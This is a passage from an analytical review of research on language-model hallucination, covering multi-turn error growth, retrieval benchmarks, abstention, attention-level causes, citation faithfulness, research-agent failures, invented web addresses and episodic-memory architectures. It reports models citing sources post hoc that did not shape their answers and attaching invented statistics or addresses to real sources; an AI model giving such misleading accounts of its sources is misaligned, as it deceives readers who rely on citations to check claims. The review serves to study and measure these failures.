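Claude also cited encyclopaedias much more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers. These papers are frequently PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the gap in content failures. If so, Opus 4.5's lead may be due as much to its choice of sources as to how carefully it read them.

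### Errors across a conversation

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from the first turn to the third. Fan and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors lead to more. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later in the research questions. The share was 20% for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166), 12.5% for GPT-5.2-thinking and about 4% for Opus 4.5.

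These repeats show that some errors carry over, but they are too few to establish that carry-over explains the rise, especially for Opus 4.5, which repeated only 10 of 256 bad references. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In law, the simulated user had instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, which pushes the conversation towards details on which models are less accurate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to correct the first answer and then ask the same follow-up, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running sums.

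In coding conversations, the rate fell with later turns. They tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer chances to invent a package. This suggests that the kind of question matters at least as much as the number of turns.

### What the rates leave out

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations and checked up to five claims from each response. This gives at most 1,500 claims per model and field, enough to detect the large effects of search. The cap on claims per response also keeps models that write longer answers from dominating the results.

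But the sample doesn't measure recall, so a model can lower its error rate by making only safe, general claims. The rate also doesn't measure the number of false statements in a full answer. If search leads a model to make twice as many claims and cuts its error rate by a third, the answer contains a third more errors.

The judge also misses some errors. In the three fields that require citations, it scores only cited claims, so it doesn't catch uncited falsehoods. If it can't open a source because of a paywall or a broken link, it doesn't count the claim as a hallucination.

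The measured benefit of search on HalluHard also comes from only two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, both about a year old. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because the judge couldn't open the links it returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search to test.

### Tests with few errors left

Retrieval looks much more effective on other tests, such as SimpleQA, whose short, undisputed answers suit a search engine well. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly with web search, and that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o Search Preview, reached 90%. Without search, o4-mini answered only about a fifth correctly. Around 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong, so there is little room left to improve.

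LongFact asks for long answers, some about concepts and others about specific objects. OpenAI tested five of its 2025 models with browsing on LongFact and on FActScore's biographies. OpenAI also tested those five and two others, GPT-4o and a GPT-5 model, without browsing. These are the lowest and highest hallucination rates in each group:

| Test | Five models with browsing | Seven models without browsing |
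|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.6–4.5% | 0.8–5.9% |
| LongFact, objects | 0.8–5.1% | 1.1–9.6% |
| FActScore biographies | 1.0–5.7% | 3.7–37.7% |

The two extra models make the upper ends of the ranges hard to compare, but the lower ends are more informative. On LongFact's concept questions, the best model without browsing already made so few errors that search could hardly help. Search had more room to help on biographies, where the best model without browsing had an error rate of 3.7% and three of the five models with browsing had rates of about 2% or less.

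LongFact is easy partly because the web covers its topics thoroughly, so the facts appear many times in models' training data. HalluHard includes rarely cited papers by design. Search therefore helps little when the model has already learned the facts, but helps a lot when the facts are obscure but available online, provided the model can open and use the source.

### Separate scores for knowledge, search and supplied documents

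Google DeepMind's FACTS suite tests several ways of getting facts and scores each one separately. One part asks factual questions with no search allowed, another gives the model a search tool, and another tests grounding in supplied text. A fourth part, on images, has little bearing on retrieval. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these scores:

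| Model | No search | With search | Supplied documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

The models differ far more in accuracy when they answer from memory than when they can search. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are 46 points apart, but with search the gap is under 11. A ranking based on closed-book questions is therefore of little use to a developer who plans to use search. Claude may also have declined to answer some of the 69.4% of closed-book questions that it didn't get right.

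Claude's accuracy was 43 points higher with search, but each part uses a different set of questions, so some of that difference may come from how hard the questions are. For the same reason, the lower scores on supplied documents don't prove that models do worse when given the evidence than when they have to find it. Still, all three models fell at least 30 points short of a perfect score on supplied documents, so having the documents is not enough to ensure accurate answers.

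### Why rates from different tests can't be compared

Without web search, the GPT-5 family had hallucination rates of around 1% on LongFact and 64.8% to 85.1% on HalluHard, although both tests involve long answers. The rates differ because HalluHard uses obscure topics, requires a citation for every claim, and fails a claim if its citation contains a mistake.

Two tests can agree on what an error is and still report different error rates because they use different denominators. The model in the earlier example, with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, has a hallucination rate of 50% on AA-Omniscience. Its error rate is 20% of all questions and 25% of the questions it tried to answer. Counting errors by whole response, as HalluHard does for code, changes the figure again. If each response makes five independent claims and 10% of claims are wrong, 41% of responses contain at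 least one error.

GPT-6 Astra is an extreme case. Its rate on AA-Omniscience was 50%, while OpenAI's launch announcement in September 2026 gave a hallucination rate of 2%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reported that OpenAI had revised several results around the launch. A summary of that story on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), traces the change in the hallucination rate through archived copies of the page. The rate was 4.2% in the first five copies, the last from 3:11 p.m., and 2% in a copy from 5:20 p.m.

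OpenAI told *Fortune* that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the testing software and the run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate. That explanation is reasonable, but a variation of a few points is larger than the 2% rate itself, so buyers can learn almost nothing from a small gap between two companies' models when rates are this low.

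## Why answers depart from retrieved evidence

A system that searches before it answers can go wrong because the search missed the evidence, or because the model had the evidence and didn't follow it. The total error rate combines the two:

$$P(\text{error}) = P(\text{missing})\,P(\text{error} \mid \text{missing}) + P(\text{present})\,P(\text{error} \mid \text{present})$$

Suppose the search finds the evidence for 90% of questions, and the model answers wrongly 60% of the time without the evidence and 10% of the time with it. The total error rate is then 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 10%, or 15%, and perfect retrieval would reduce it only to 10%.

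| Change | Errors without the evidence | Errors with the evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| Search always finds the evidence | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Model errs half as often with the evidence | 6% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Model declines more, and errs only 20% of the time without the evidence | 2% | 9% | 11% |

In this example, having the model read more carefully or decline to answer more often helps almost as much as giving it a perfect search engine. The calculation assumes that changing one rate leaves the others alone, which is rarely true in real systems. Fetching more passages, for instance, can change all the rates.

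### Missing or incomplete evidence

To use the formula, someone has to decide whether the retrieved text contains enough to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it gives a definite and plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

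A passage that clearly states a false answer also counts as sufficient. This makes the label usable in a running system, where nobody knows the right answer yet, but "sufficient" evidence can still mislead.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, judged whether a text had enough information to answer a question. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult questions. A check for whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the text agreed on only 81%. This check can fail because a passage can mention Paris, for instance, without saying who lives there.

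Joren and colleagues then compared how models from 2024 answered these questions, using the human labels. The context was sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. The last column combines the two error rates with the formula:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Declined, insufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
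| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 26.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 29.6% |

If retrieval always supplied sufficient context and the rates stayed the same, Claude's overall error rate would fall by 15 points and GPT-4o's by about one. GPT-4o would still benefit, because it would answer many questions that it now declines. The groups are so small that one question changes a rate by about two points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the value of better retrieval clearly depends on what a model does without evidence.

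Retrieval can make models less cautious. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer every question without retrieval but only 18.6% of them with it. Claude declined 84.1% without retrieval and 52% with it. Much of this drop is welcome, because the retrieved text let the models answer correctly. But Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of text also makes a model more confident. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, models with retrieval gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

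### Deciding when to decline

Declining to answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of such questions in the larger tests. Some were yes/no questions, which a model can guess correctly half the time. In others, the model combined one fact from the passage with its parametric memory. For example, one question asked which role an actress from a certain film played in *Married... with Children*, and the retrieved text named the film's actresses but not their television roles.

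Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge them repeatedly. A logistic regression then used the label and the estimate to predict the probability that the answer was a hallucination. The system declined to answer when that probability was above a threshold that the developer could adjust.

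Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it instead declines the 30 riskiest, 20 of which it would have got wrong, it gets 50 of the remaining 70 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 71%, but it gives ten fewer right answers.

The method raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions answered. For Gemma on one question set, the gain over using the model's confidence alone exceeded ten points at the strictest thresholds. The sufficiency label added nothing on MuSiQue, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly.

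Training a model to decline questions was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. On MuSiQue, the model declined 11.8% of questions before training and about 2% or less afterwards, while its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. The model seems to have learned to answer rather than decline because most of its training examples contained answers.

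### When the passage and the model's memory disagree

A retrieved passage can conflict with what the model learned in training. For example, a model may have learned that a company's head office is in Leeds, while a newly retrieved notice reports a move to York. If the model still answers "Leeds", its parametric memory has overridden correct evidence.

A model should not always trust the retrieved passage, because some passages are wrong, like the leaflet that misdated the Eiffel Tower. Joren and colleagues describe earlier experiments that created conflicts by replacing a name in a passage with a false one, or by having a model write a passage supporting the false name. These experiments can measure whether a model follows its documents, but a model that always follows them will repeat the false name. To handle real conflicts well, a model needs other information, such as each source's date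 and reliability.

A conflict doesn't always produce an error, as Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ReDeEP*. Models can also depart from a document without any conflict, by adding information it doesn't contain.

### Additions to a supplied document

Summarising a supplied document requires no search, so any unsupported statement arises when the model writes its answer from the text. Vectara, which sells retrieval software and a hallucination detector, publicly ranks models on this task. A newer version of the ranking, launched around November 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. Its detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

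At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. The more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. These figures are about a year old, but they show that general ability and strong scores on hard problems don't guarantee faithful summaries. Models that reason before answering may be more inclined to draw conclusions, which this prompt forbids even when they are true, but Vectara did not test that explanation.

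The rates are percentages of summaries with at least one unsupported claim. If each summary contains 15 independent claims, a rate near 14% could mean that only about 1% of claims lack support. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles.

Measured hallucination rates also depend on the choice of judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, a language model that is given human-labeled examples of hallucinations before it judges a new response. It covers summaries, question answering and descriptions of data. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Both rankings come from work at Vectara, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

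### Copying from the text and adding from memory

Sun and colleagues studied the internal workings of models to find the cause of such departures. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier text. A feed-forward network, a block of weights that processes each position separately, then adds information, including facts learned in training. Both add to a running representation that the model uses to predict the next token. Some attention heads, called copying heads, tend to make the tokens they attend to more likely in the output.

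Sun and colleagues scored attention heads and feed-forward networks separately. A head's context score measures how similar the newly written token's internal representation is to the average representation of the 10% of retrieved tokens that the head attends to most. A feed-forward network's knowledge score measures how much the model's word predictions change from just before the network acts to just after. A large change suggests that the network contributed a lot to the prediction.

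The scores were applied to Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a set of responses in which people had marked the hallucinations. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, context scores were higher for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. Knowledge scores in the later layers were higher for hallucinated responses. The heads most closely linked to hallucination also tended to be copying heads.

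Their detector combines the two:

$$\text{hallucination score} = \alpha \sum P - \beta \sum E$$

$P$ stands for the knowledge scores of selected later networks, $E$ for the context scores of selected copying heads, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. On Llama 2 7B, the better version of the detector ranked a hallucinated response above a truthful one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best earlier method and 50% for chance, so the internal scores helped a little.

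A model can also attend to the right evidence and still give an answer that departs from it. In 77.5% of the cases where Llama 2 hallucinated, GPT-4o judged that the model's attention heads had attended to the relevant span of the document.

#### Which findings are causal

The score differences and the 77.5% figure are correlations. A harder question could both lower the context score and cause a hallucination, without either causing the other. The knowledge score is also an indirect measure, because a network can change the predictions by correcting grammar as well as by adding a fact.

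To test cause and effect, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise. Separately, they multiplied the output of five knowledge-storing networks by ten. Each change made truthful responses less likely, and by significantly more than the same change to neighbouring components. This is evidence that these parts affect whether the model can produce a truthful response. It doesn't establish that ordinary hallucinations start there, because damaging a part the model needs will harm its output even if hallucinations usually have another cause.

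A gentler intervention comes closer to testing that. When a token's hallucination score passed a threshold, the software strengthened the copying heads and weakened the knowledge-storing networks. GPT-4o rated the adjusted Llama models somewhat more truthful than the originals. This supports the explanation, but the result relies on another model's ratings and covers only models of up to 13 billion parameters that are now at least two years old.

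### Citations added after the answer

A correct citation doesn't prove that the model used the source. Suppose a model states from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then searches the retrieved documents for one that supports the statement. The citation is correct, but the model would have written the same thing without the document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and influenced it.

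Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for supporting sources, so their citations can't show where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained for retrieval and which had a better chance of citing faithfully. For each question, taken from real Google searches, the model read five passages and wrote an answer with citations.

They then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. The bare phrase gave no reason to cite that passage. After the model answered again, they checked whether the same phrase reappeared and whether the model now cited the altered passage for it. The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of cases. Among those, the results depended on where the phrase was:

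| Passage that received the phrase | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Relevant passage that the first answer had not cited | 57% |
| Passage that the first answer had cited for something else | 55% |

This suggests that the model chooses citations partly by matching words. It is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because a relevant passage may already have partly supported the statement, and the added phrase could then make it a reasonable source. Wallat and colleagues present the 57% as the share of citations that may be unfaithful, but they measured it on passages they had altered. They tested one model on one set of questions, and acknowledge that the added text might have changed how the model produced its answer.

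A more direct test would be to change the relevant fact in the source and check whether the answer changes. Reliance on the source matters when documents are updated. If a company's refund period falls from 30 days to 14, a model that answers from memory and cites the policy afterwards may still answer 30. A correct citation is still useful to a reader who only wants to verify a single statement, whatever the model relied on.

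### Errors at each stage of a research report

A research agent makes many decisions before it writes its report, and each can depart from the evidence. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs these decisions from the records that six agents displayed while they worked. It splits each record into planned actions and atomic claims, then checks the claims against the documents the agent retrieved.

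Their test, DeepHalluBench, has 100 tasks. They chose 75 because two other agents had hallucinated heavily on them, and created 25 unanswerable questions by altering details in answerable ones. The rates below therefore describe performance on tasks chosen to provoke errors:

| Agent | Planning: requirements ignored | Writing: claims with no support in retrieved documents | Writing: claims that cite the wrong document | Planning: steps built on an earlier hallucination |
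|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 18.8% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 4.2% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 18.4% | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 10.5% | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Salesforce | 28.5% | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.9% |
| Grok | not visible | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible |

An agent can ignore a requirement without stating anything false, for example by listing part-time jobs for a user who asked for full-time ones. OpenAI's agent met the most requirements but also made more unsupported claims than any other agent except Grok. Salesforce's agent made few unsupported claims but often cited the wrong source for supported ones.

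The 25 unanswerable questions tested whether agents would decline to answer. Gemini's agent correctly rejected none of them. Salesforce's rejected 80%, but got none of 25 answerable questions right. OpenAI's scored 28% on each set.

#### Evidence that agents retrieve but don't use

Agents used far fewer passages from later searches than from earlier ones, even when the later results were more relevant. They may stop looking for new information once they have formed an answer. Zhan and colleagues also found that agents preferred information that appeared in many passages. Agents ignored 83.6% of small groups of similar, highly relevant passages and 74.4% of large ones.

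The counting method could explain much of that second difference. A group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it, so larger groups had more chances to count. If an agent had a 5% chance of using each passage, independent of the others, it would use at least one passage from a group of two about 10% of the time, and from a group of five about 23% of the time.

#### How far errors spread

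Zhan and colleagues name propagation as a main cause of failure, but fewer than 2% of planned steps in the table were built on an earlier hallucination. They rely more on a separate analysis that linked two false claims whenever the earlier one implied the later one. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started these chains occurred in the first third of the process.

An early error has more text after it in which to reappear, so the errors that reappear will inevitably be somewhat concentrated near the start. When one claim implies a later one, the later claim may just repeat the first, and both may come from the same misleading document. These results are consistent with self-conditioning, but they don't show that correcting the first error would have prevented the rest.

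### Tracing an error to one agent

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced faulty sentences back through this chain. They compared each agent's output only with what that agent had received, so an agent was not blamed for faithfully passing on an earlier mistake.

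For each sentence, a language model looks for support in the agent's input. If the input doesn't fully support the sentence, it is a hallucination. If the sentence is fully supported, the method checks whether the supporting text had citations and whether the agent kept them. When the sentence passes every check, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the text and repeats the process. On 50 sentences, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

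The main results come from 20 research tasks on AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia:

| Part of AI-Q | Sampled outputs with a mistake | Share of errors in final reports |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | none listed |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, but the orchestrator accounted for nearly six times as many errors in the final reports, partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The tracing rule also makes this result more likely, because it works backwards and stops at the first agent that fails. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error counts only against the orchestrator.

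Differences in how the studies trace and count errors help reconcile the result with DeepHalluBench, where many chains of errors began early. Zhan and colleagues trace a false claim to its earliest appearance, while Hirsch and colleagues stop at the most recent fault. Hirsch and colleagues also count missing citations, which often arise when an agent combines notes into a report. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were problems with citations.

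The other two systems, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, failed differently. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator and the agent that writes individual chapters each caused about half of the final errors, and some reports cited internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every role, and 95% of its final errors were hallucinations. It often attached an invented statistic to a real source. The weaker model may explain these errors, but Hirsch and colleagues did not test the same system with different models.

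#### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues tried two separate changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages that the notes cited, since those extracts contained few mistakes. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support, while citation precision measures how many of the citations given are appropriate. The figures after ± are standard errors:

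| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points, but the uncertainty is as large as the gain. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between the original and the version with extracts would be about 5.7 points. Comparing the versions task by task could be more precise, because they all handled the same tasks. The 6.5-point rise in precision from using extracts is more convincing, and it fits the finding that information degrades when one agent rewrites another's work.

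After the instructions changed, the orchestrator's share of final errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%. The researcher's share rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, as it would if other agents made fewer errors. With either repair, about three in ten claims that needed support still lacked it.

### Web addresses that do not exist

Some of the web addresses that language models cite don't work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the addresses that ten systems from 2024 and 2025 cited in research answers. When an address didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the address as hallucinated if the archive had no copy, since a copy meant that the page had existed and later disappeared.

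Between 3% and 13% of addresses had no archived copy. These are five of the ten systems:

| System | Addresses tested | Not working | No archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

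Most of OpenAI Deep Research's broken links led to pages that had once existed, which suggests that it retrieved them, perhaps from an outdated index. None of GPT-4o Search Preview's broken links had an archived copy, so it may have made up plausible addresses. Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds, but the true rates could also be lower, because a real page that vanished without being archived would count as hallucinated.

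In a separate test of 168,021 web addresses across 32 fields, the share that didn't work ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share reached 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where readers may most need the source.

A broken link is easy for software to detect, unlike an unsupported claim. Rao and colleagues built a tool called urlhealth, which requests each page and checks a web archive if the page is missing. Models could call it while answering and replace any link that failed. On 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

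These final rates are probably a little too low. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visitors, and 11% of 600 such addresses were inaccessible when checked in a real browser. The results also list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses as hallucinated, which can't be right if only 0.6% failed to work. Still, the improvement is far larger than these discrepancies.

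The tool may reduce failed addresses partly because the model cites less when using it. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 addresses per question in the larger test but only 11 when it used the tool. The model also has to act on the tool's warnings. The smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, in some cases for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final addresses still failed.

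Checking links corrects only reference failures, which were a small part of the errors that remained on HalluHard's research questions after search.

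## Episodic memory inside the model's attention

Retrieval copies outside text into the context window, where the model may still fail to use it. Some research systems build an episodic memory into the model itself by searching or compressing its internal record of the text it processes.

### The key-value cache

When a model reads a token, its attention heads compute a key, which is used to judge how relevant the token is to later text, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The key-value cache stores both, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Attention compares each new query with the stored keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better.

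The cache loses nothing, but it is large. For a model with 32 layers and 32 sets of keys and values per layer, it takes up 9.8 GB for 20,000 tokens and 488 GB for a million, according to *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues, 2024).

A few tokens usually receive most of the attention, so a system can search the cache for the keys that best match the query and ignore the rest. In the earlier calculation with a million neutral tokens, the evidence received 2% of the attention. If a search kept the evidence and a thousand of the neutral tokens, the evidence's share would rise to 96%. Rival statements would remain a problem, because their keys match the query almost as well as the evidence's keys do.

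### How EM-LLM stores and recalls events

EM-LLM, the system that Fountas and colleagues built, adds such a search to existing models without further training. The first 128 tokens and a few thousand recent ones stay in ordinary attention. Everything in between goes into a store of events. A new event starts at token $x_t$ when its surprise exceeds a threshold:

$$-\log P(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1}) > \mu + \gamma\sigma$$

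Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of surprise over a recent stretch of text, and the developer chooses $\gamma$. A token that the model gave a probability of 13.5% has a surprise of 2, and one with a probability of 0.25% has a surprise of 6. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so finding the boundaries takes almost no extra computation.

Suppose the last five tokens had surprises of 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2, and $\gamma$ is 1. The next three tokens have surprises of 6, 4 and 1:

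| Surprise | Mean of previous five | Standard deviation | Threshold | New event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.63 | 2.63 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.72 | 4.52 | No |
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.50 | 4.90 | No |

A surprise of 4 would have started an event one token earlier, but the jump to 6 raised the threshold.

A surprising word may appear only after the subject has changed. If a story moves from a kitchen to a garden, the first surprising word might be "hedgehog", two sentences into the garden scene. EM-LLM can therefore adjust a boundary by trying every position back to the previous boundary. It picks the position that makes the keys within an event most similar to one another and least similar to those outside it.

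Each layer of the model recalls events by comparing its current query with a few representative tokens from each event and loading the events that match best. It can also load the events just before and after them. This could help with a sentence such as "It closed the Leeds factory", which makes sense only with the earlier mention of Harlow Foods. Different layers can load different events, whereas ordinary retrieval gives every layer the same passages.

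### What EM-LLM gained

Fountas and colleagues compared EM-LLM with a strong retriever and with full context, in which the model attends to the whole input. All three used Llama 3.1 8B. These averages are calculated from the published scores on 15 tasks from LongBench, a collection of long-text tests, and on one task from another benchmark:

| Tasks | Retrieval | Full context | EM-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
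| The 15 LongBench tasks | 36.4 | 39.3 | 51.6 |
| Six question-answering tasks | 41.6 | 43.8 | 41.3 |
| Summaries of reports, meetings and news | 27.2 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Question sorting, chat summaries and two code tasks | 15.5 | 12.7 | 61.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions on long books | 64.2 | 58.1 | 44.5 |

EM-LLM's 12-point lead over full context comes entirely from the four tasks in the fourth row. Without them, full context leads by 49.0 to 47.9. The scores on those four tasks are also hard to believe. On one, which involves sorting questions into categories, the same model got 4.5% right with full context and 71.5% with EM-LLM. The low score seems more likely to come from a problem with prompts or answer formats than from poor memory, since with the same retriever, the older Llama 3 scored 65% on that task and Llama 3.1 only 22.5%.

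The benefit of surprise-based boundaries is also small. InfLLM, an earlier system that searches the cache in fixed-size blocks, averaged 51.1 on the same 15 tasks with Llama 3.1. Across five base models, the best version of EM-LLM beat it by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Adjusting the boundaries didn't improve the average with Llama 3.1. Processing was 12% slower than with InfLLM when EM-LLM used surprise alone, and 62% slower when it also adjusted the boundaries.

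Fountas and colleagues also hid a passkey in filler text. They report that EM-LLM could retrieve it across 10 million tokens, although their 100% accuracy figure is for inputs of up to 5.12 million. This shows that the search works at a scale where full attention is impractical. But the test contains one distinctive item and requires no reasoning, so it doesn't show that a model could use 10 million tokens of real documents. The five base models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most eight billion parameters.

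### EpMAN: weighting passages by relevance

Chaudhury, Das and colleagues (2025), in *EpMAN*, divide a document into passages of 256 tokens and store the keys and values for each. A retriever scores every passage for relevance to the question and usually keeps the best five. The model then multiplies each passage's values by its relevance score:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i\, r_i\, v_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the ordinary attention weight of a token, $r_i$ the relevance of its passage and $v_i$ its value. Suppose attention gives the evidence a weight of 0.3 and a distracting passage 0.5. If their relevance scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the weights become 0.27 and 0.10, so the evidence now counts for more than the distracting passage.

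If the retriever swapped those scores, the evidence would almost disappear. Chaudhury and colleagues therefore trained the model on passages in random order, with random relevance scores between 0.9 and 1.0, so that it learned to find the evidence even when the retriever ranked it low. When answering, the model could also read the passages on either side of each selected one.

They tested this on inputs of 16,000 to 256,000 tokens containing misleading facts similar to the right answer. The tests also replaced names throughout, so that the model couldn't answer from parametric memory. The base model was Mistral 7B:

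| Test | Mistral alone | Mistral with retrieval | EpMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact recall, 16K tokens | 65.3% | 74.2% | 81.8% |
| Fact recall, 256K tokens | 11.5% | 69.0% | 80.2% |
| MultifieldQA, average of all lengths | 43.0% | 69.7% | 74.3% |
| LooGLE, average of all lengths | 45.4% | 77.4% | 75.9% |

Mistral alone did badly on the longest inputs partly because Chaudhury and colleagues cut out the middle to fit its context window. The comparison with retrieval is fairer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of episodic attention, because EpMAN's model also had special training on questions with distracting passages and the model in the retrieval baseline had none.

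The version that used the exact relevance scores averaged only 48.2% on fact recall, compared with 77.7% for the version in the table, which read the selected passages and their neighbours without those scores. The gains therefore seem to come more from the noisy training and the neighbouring passages than from fine-grained weighting.

### Larimar: a memory matrix of fixed size

EM-LLM and EpMAN keep the keys and values of every token, so their stores grow with the text. Das, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Larimar*, use a matrix whose size stays the same, with 512 rows of 768 numbers. An encoder turns each short text into a list of 768 numbers, and the system writes a batch of texts by solving:

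$$\min_M \lVert Z - WM \rVert^2$$

$Z$ holds the encoded texts, $M$ is the memory, and $W$ determines how much each row of $M$ contributes to each text. The solution takes one calculation and no training. To recall something, the system encodes a query, reads a blend of rows from $M$, and passes the result to a language model, which turns it into text.

The matrix can hold about as many separate texts as it has rows, so a developer can add rows to store more. Recall was close to 100% for up to 512 facts and fell to 82% for 1,024, because the matrix then holds only the best compromise between the facts.

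Larimar can also remove a fact from its memory. After Das and colleagues wrote 512 facts and removed one, the smaller version of Larimar recalled the removed fact 0.1% of the time and the others 99.7% of the time. With 1,024 facts, it recalled only 79% of the remaining facts.

### Titans: a memory that learns while reading

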